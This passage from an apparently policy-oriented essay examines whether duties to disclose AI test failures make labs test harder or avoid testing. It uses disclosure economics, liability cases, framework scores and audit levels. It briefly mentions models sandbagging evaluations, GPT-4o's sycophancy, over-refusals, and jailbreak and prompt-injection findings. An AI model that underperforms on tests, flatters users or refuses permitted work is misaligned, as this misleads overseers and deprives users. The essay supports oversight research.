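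This is a good objection to a policy that a lab chose for its publicity value. But a lab can also estimate the harms first and then write a policy that commits it to report on the worst. The EU code works roughly this way. Its four compulsory risks were chosen partly for how much damage they could do. Companies must also look for other risks, and must estimate the probability and severity of each risk before they report it.

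The public promise is still useful because abandoning it quietly is harder than adjusting an estimate of expected harm. Suppose one expert thinks a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, and another thinks the chance is 1 in a million. The first estimate implies 10 expected deaths a year, and the second implies 0.1. If wrong drug doses would cause one death a year, the experts would disagree about which problem is worse. A lab in a hurry could choose whichever estimate justified the cheaper tests, and outsiders might never know.

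A policy that ranks failures by harm will still miss those that nobody has imagined. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. In the 1,000-hour example, the lab could set aside 100 hours for testers to look wherever they liked and commit to publishing the most serious failure they found, whatever it was.

### What to withhold

A lab can promise to disclose a failure without telling everyone how to reproduce it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether defenders have the resources to look for a solution, whether one exists, and how easily it can spread.

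Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that publication helps defenders as often in AI research as in ordinary software. Some harmful uses exploit people and institutions, which nobody can change quickly.

Their approach suggests different rules for different findings. A new type of prompt injection affects many deployers, who can respond by limiting what their agents may do. The lab should therefore tell them first, then publish a general description once they have had time to act. A working biological jailbreak needs stricter limits because no software update protects people from a pathogen. It calls for the split that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for their clearing house, in which labs and officials receive the full technique and the public learns only its severity and the response time.

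Test scores for dangerous capabilities are usually safer to publish than the questions and answers behind them. If even the scores are too sensitive, Bowen and colleagues suggest that the lab say whether the model crossed a threshold and give the details to a government institute, which could write a public summary. Examples of over-refusal are mostly harmless to publish and help users check the lab's claims, but a complete list of what a classifier blocks and allows could show attackers where to probe.

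A company's promises are harder to check when the evidence is secret. The EU code lets companies remove sensitive details from their public summaries, but the AI Office still gets the full report. In California, developers can confidentially submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Plural Policy. In both cases, officials can question the company's claims if they have the expertise and time.

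Labs can still publish much of what readers need to judge a search. For a jailbreak test, this includes the model version, the number of attempts, the hours spent, and the testers' skill and access. Feffer and colleagues suggest that labs describe their instructions by features such as length and subject when the exact wording would be risky to publish. These details would give attackers little help, and without them the public can't tell whether a lab that reports finding nothing had experts search for 300 hours or spent only an afternoon on the test.

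## Does a duty to disclose make a lab look harder or look away?

A lab that must publish bad test results can avoid them by not testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this problem for companies in general, comparing a rule that makes a company tell buyers everything it learns about its product's dangers with one that lets it keep quiet. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers more of what the company knows, but the company may know less because it has less reason to test.

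In one model, a company can pay to find out how dangerous its product is, at a cost that varies from company to company. If a company discloses nothing, buyers can't tell whether it has bad news or never tested.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a product is worth 100 to its maker if buyers know it is safe and 40 if they know it is dangerous. The product has a 30% chance of being dangerous, so untested it is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. A test costs 2 and is always accurate.

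If the company has to disclose the result, it doesn't test, because testing would give it the same average of 82 minus the price of the test, or 80.

If a company is allowed to hide a bad result, it can sell a dangerous product as though it had never tested it. Buyers will only partly distrust silence, because some silent companies really haven't tested. Suppose 50 companies out of 100 can't afford the test and the other 50 run it. On average, 15 of those 50 find a danger and say nothing. A silent company's product is worth (50 × 82 + 15 × 40) / 65, or about 72, on average. A company that tests can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 72 − 2, or about 90, which is more than the 72 it would get without testing, so it tests.

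Now suppose the company can remove the danger for 5. Testing is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 95 − 2 = 96.5, even if it has to disclose everything.

| Rule and type of danger | Value without testing | Value with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Must disclose, can't remove the danger | 82 | 80 |
| May stay silent, can't remove the danger | About 72 | About 90 |
| Must disclose, can remove the danger for 5 | 82 | 96.5 |

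Under compulsory disclosure, testing is worthwhile as long as removing the danger costs less than about 53. It is also worthwhile if an attempted fix costs 5 and works only one time in five. A duty to disclose therefore most discourages the search for failures that a company can't fix, or can fix only by giving up much of the product's value.

The example exaggerates the effect. In the original model, some companies test even when they have to disclose the result, because knowing the risk lets them set a better price. Polinsky and Shavell show that either requiring disclosure or allowing silence can be better for society, because allowing silence produces more good news for buyers but keeps bad news hidden, which with AI could include a way to build a weapon.

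### Which failures would a lab rather not find?

Of the problems a lab might find in its model, dangerous capabilities come closest to being impossible to remove. The knowledge that lets a model help with a weapon may also make it useful to biologists, so the lab can't simply delete it. Safeguards only partly solve the problem, and if the lab plans to let people download the model, it may have to cancel the release after a bad test result.

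A lab can usually block a particular jailbreak or prompt injection once it has found it, so it has a reason to look for more. It has less reason to find out how quickly an expert could break the repaired model, because it may not be able to slow the expert down much.

A lab has the least to fear from finding over-refusals, since it can often fix them by retraining a classifier. Harmful outputs that nobody asked for vary more in how hard they are to fix. OpenAI reversed GPT-4o's sycophancy in about a day by restoring the old version, but models have kept making up facts for many generations.

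Polinsky and Shavell assume that the buyer bears the risk. Someone who learns that an assistant might leak their bank statements will pay less for it, but few customers will pay less because it could help a stranger make a poison. For dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks, the drop from 100 to 40 would come mainly from governments, courts and the press. The public lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks over one disputed bypass.

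### A weak test can pay better than none

The model also assumes that a test reveals the truth. Tests of AI models often don't, and a lab can choose how thoroughly to test. Suppose a weaker test costs 1 and catches the danger only half the time. The product then passes 85% of the time. If buyers take a pass at face value, the company can expect 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 40 − 1 = 90, compared with 80 if it runs the thorough test and 82 if it runs none.

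If buyers know how weak the test is, they value a product that passed at only about 89. The company can then expect 81, so it's better off not testing. A duty to disclose may therefore lead to a lot of careless testing, unless readers can judge how good the tests were.

### The fear of lawsuits

The evidence that AI labs look away is indirect, and much of it concerns liability. Under US law, a developer can be liable for negligence if it fails to take reasonable care and someone gets hurt. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that companies may avoid investigating or documenting risks because the record could later help plaintiffs.

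This fear cannot arise in Polinsky and Shavell's version of negligence, where courts know exactly how much care is enough and a careful company never loses. Real courts have to work out from documents what a company knew and did. In *USA Trends and Developments*, a guide by lawyers at BakerHostetler, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) imagine a trial in which an AI company has had to hand over its testing data and early drafts of its safety language, and the plaintiffs begin their argument with "They knew people would trust it".

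But ignorance is a weak defence. Plaintiffs can point to widely recognised risks, such as hallucinations and misuse, to argue that a company should have expected the harm, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Courts also treat a departure from industry practice as strong evidence of negligence, so a lab that skips tests its competitors run is taking a risk.

A wrongful-death suit against OpenAI alleges that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings about sycophancy and squeezed months of safety testing into a week, according to AI Standard of Care, a website about AI liability. OpenAI denies the allegations. The policy group Fathom notes that emerging AI still has few legal precedents, so a lab's lawyers can't be sure whether a damaging test result or a missing one would hurt more in court.

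Labs care about liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, but backed away after public criticism. They suspect that fear of liability also gives labs a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. The testimony is evidence that OpenAI wanted less liability, but it doesn't show that the company tested its models less.

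A lab can also publish a bad result and call it minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that labs understate severity to protect their reputations, and their argument fits the model well. A lab that can downplay its results gets much of the benefit of silence, so it still has a reason to search for failures, but the public learns less from what it finds.

### What safety frameworks promise to look for

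*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the organisation SaferAI, scores twelve companies' written safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework omits the practice and 100% if it meets the highest standard.

One criterion was whether companies commit to looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, for example through open-ended red teaming. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might turn up new risks, and Nvidia said it may test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process designed to find them. Some scored much higher on classifying known risks, including OpenAI at 63% and Google DeepMind at 43%. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

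The model would predict this gap, because a lab that finds an unknown failure can't be sure it can fix it. But the gap has other possible causes. It is hard to write a firm commitment to find something nobody has thought of, and the criteria come from industries with decades more experience. Stelling and colleagues also scored only the frameworks, so they gave no credit for practices described elsewhere, such as the open-ended red teaming Anthropic wrote about in 2022. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had scored.

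The xAI case is more suggestive. The company's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. The final framework omitted the thresholds. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but it no longer had to explain why its model had crossed them. California can also fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so vague commitments carry less risk of a fine than precise ones.

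### Do reputation and competition already reward searching?

Labs look for bad news and often publish it. Anthropic searched its records and disclosed break-ins that some victims hadn't noticed. OpenAI ran expensive tests on gpt-oss whose results could have stopped its release.

Competition can explain some of this. As more companies test and publish good results, a company that stays silent looks worse. If 90 of the 100 companies in the example could afford the test, a silent company's product would be worth about 51 instead of 72. Outside testers add to the pressure, because a lab gains little from not knowing about a weakness that FAR.AI or Gray Swan will publish anyway. In hacking, a dangerous ability can be a selling point, since defenders want a model that finds vulnerabilities.

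Competition rewards good results, and a weak test is an easy way to get them. Competitive pressure is strongest where customers notice the failure themselves, as with needless refusals, and weakest where the failure harms other people. Competition also hasn't led companies to match each other's strongest commitments. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the strongest existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

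### A duty to test

If a company has to test as well as disclose, it can no longer get the 82 by staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate. But regulators know too little to do that, and the duties they impose can be narrow. For example, US bicycle makers have to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. A lab with a similar duty could run the biology benchmark named in the rule and miss an ability that the benchmark doesn't cover.

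Under a duty to test, the company can also choose the weak test, which is worth 90 if buyers can't tell the difference. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose regulating the quality of the search. Developers would have to list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including that they had elicited the model's full abilities. Outside experts would review the justification, and development would stop if it was inadequate. An untested or badly tested product might then be worth nothing, so even a company with a danger it couldn't remove would choose the thorough test and get 80.

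But nobody can yet justify all these assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify them for misuse, if testers can fine-tune versions without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. They see no clear way to justify them for models that might cause harm on their own. Their rule could halt frontier development if it were applied strictly today.

### What auditors would have to check

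Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act and to assess their internal controls. They must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California and New York don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

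The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the act, much of which requires a developer to write a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. If a lab's framework commits it to little open-ended testing, the auditor may approve the lab even though it does little. The audit could even discourage testing. A lab that might otherwise run a risky test and hide a bad result has more reason to skip the test if an auditor will read its internal records.

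Auditors could avoid this problem by also judging how well the lab searched. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and gives very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
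| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even with small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade detection |

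In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the peak of current practice and levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A level 1 audit poses little risk to a lab that would rather not know about a hard-to-elicit ability. At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the lab's own evaluations, attack the model more thoroughly and look for sandbagging. These auditors would have a good chance of exposing the weak test in the example. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, which would make silence less attractive.

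Auditors may also have reasons to look away, especially if they depend on labs for business. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. From level 3 on, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

### Protecting labs that search in good faith

Legislators could instead make a bad test result less damaging to a developer in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could treat investigating and documenting risks as evidence that the developer wasn't negligent.

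Suppose a record of the danger costs the company an extra 10 in lawsuits, even if it removes the danger. This lowers the expected value of testing by 3. If the company can remove the danger for 5, it tests anyway. If it can't remove the danger and has to disclose it, it wouldn't have tested even without the lawsuits. Protection from the lawsuits changes the decision only between these extremes. For example, when removing the danger costs 50, testing is worth 83 with protection and 80 without it, while not testing is worth 82, so the company tests only if it is protected.

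Legal protection would therefore help most with failures that are expensive to fix, such as a jailbreak that forces a lab to rebuild its safeguards. The protection should apply only if the lab acts on what it finds. Otherwise a lab could document a danger, do nothing about it and use that record as its defence.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also suggest strict liability for some risks, which would make a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers then ignore the danger because they know they will be compensated, so it no longer matters whether disclosure is compulsory. A record of the danger also hurts the company less in court, since plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness. But a company can't pay more than it has, and victims may never learn that a model was involved. Strict liability is therefore better suited to wrong drug doses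 than to an engineered pandemic.

### Testing by governments

A government tester has no sales to lose from a bad result. GAO investigators got attack plans from four chatbots, and the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Neither finding depended on the companies' willingness to look for failures.

Government tests can also make a lab search harder if getting caught is worse than reporting the danger. Suppose the product is worth 40 if the lab reports a danger itself, but only 20 if the government finds it first. If a thorough government test is certain, a lab that doesn't test can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, while a lab that tests can expect 80, so the lab tests. Testing is worthwhile for the lab whenever the chance of a government test is above one in three.

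This incentive disappears if officials punish a lab as severely for reporting a failure as for hiding one. The Fable suspension may have made labs worry about this, and a lab that expects the same response to its own reports has another reason not to test.

Governments also have few expert testers, and they depend on labs for access to unreleased and helpful-only models. They should use most of their testing time on dangerous capabilities, where a lab has the most to lose from a bad result. They can leave over-refusals to the labs, which already have good commercial reasons to find them.
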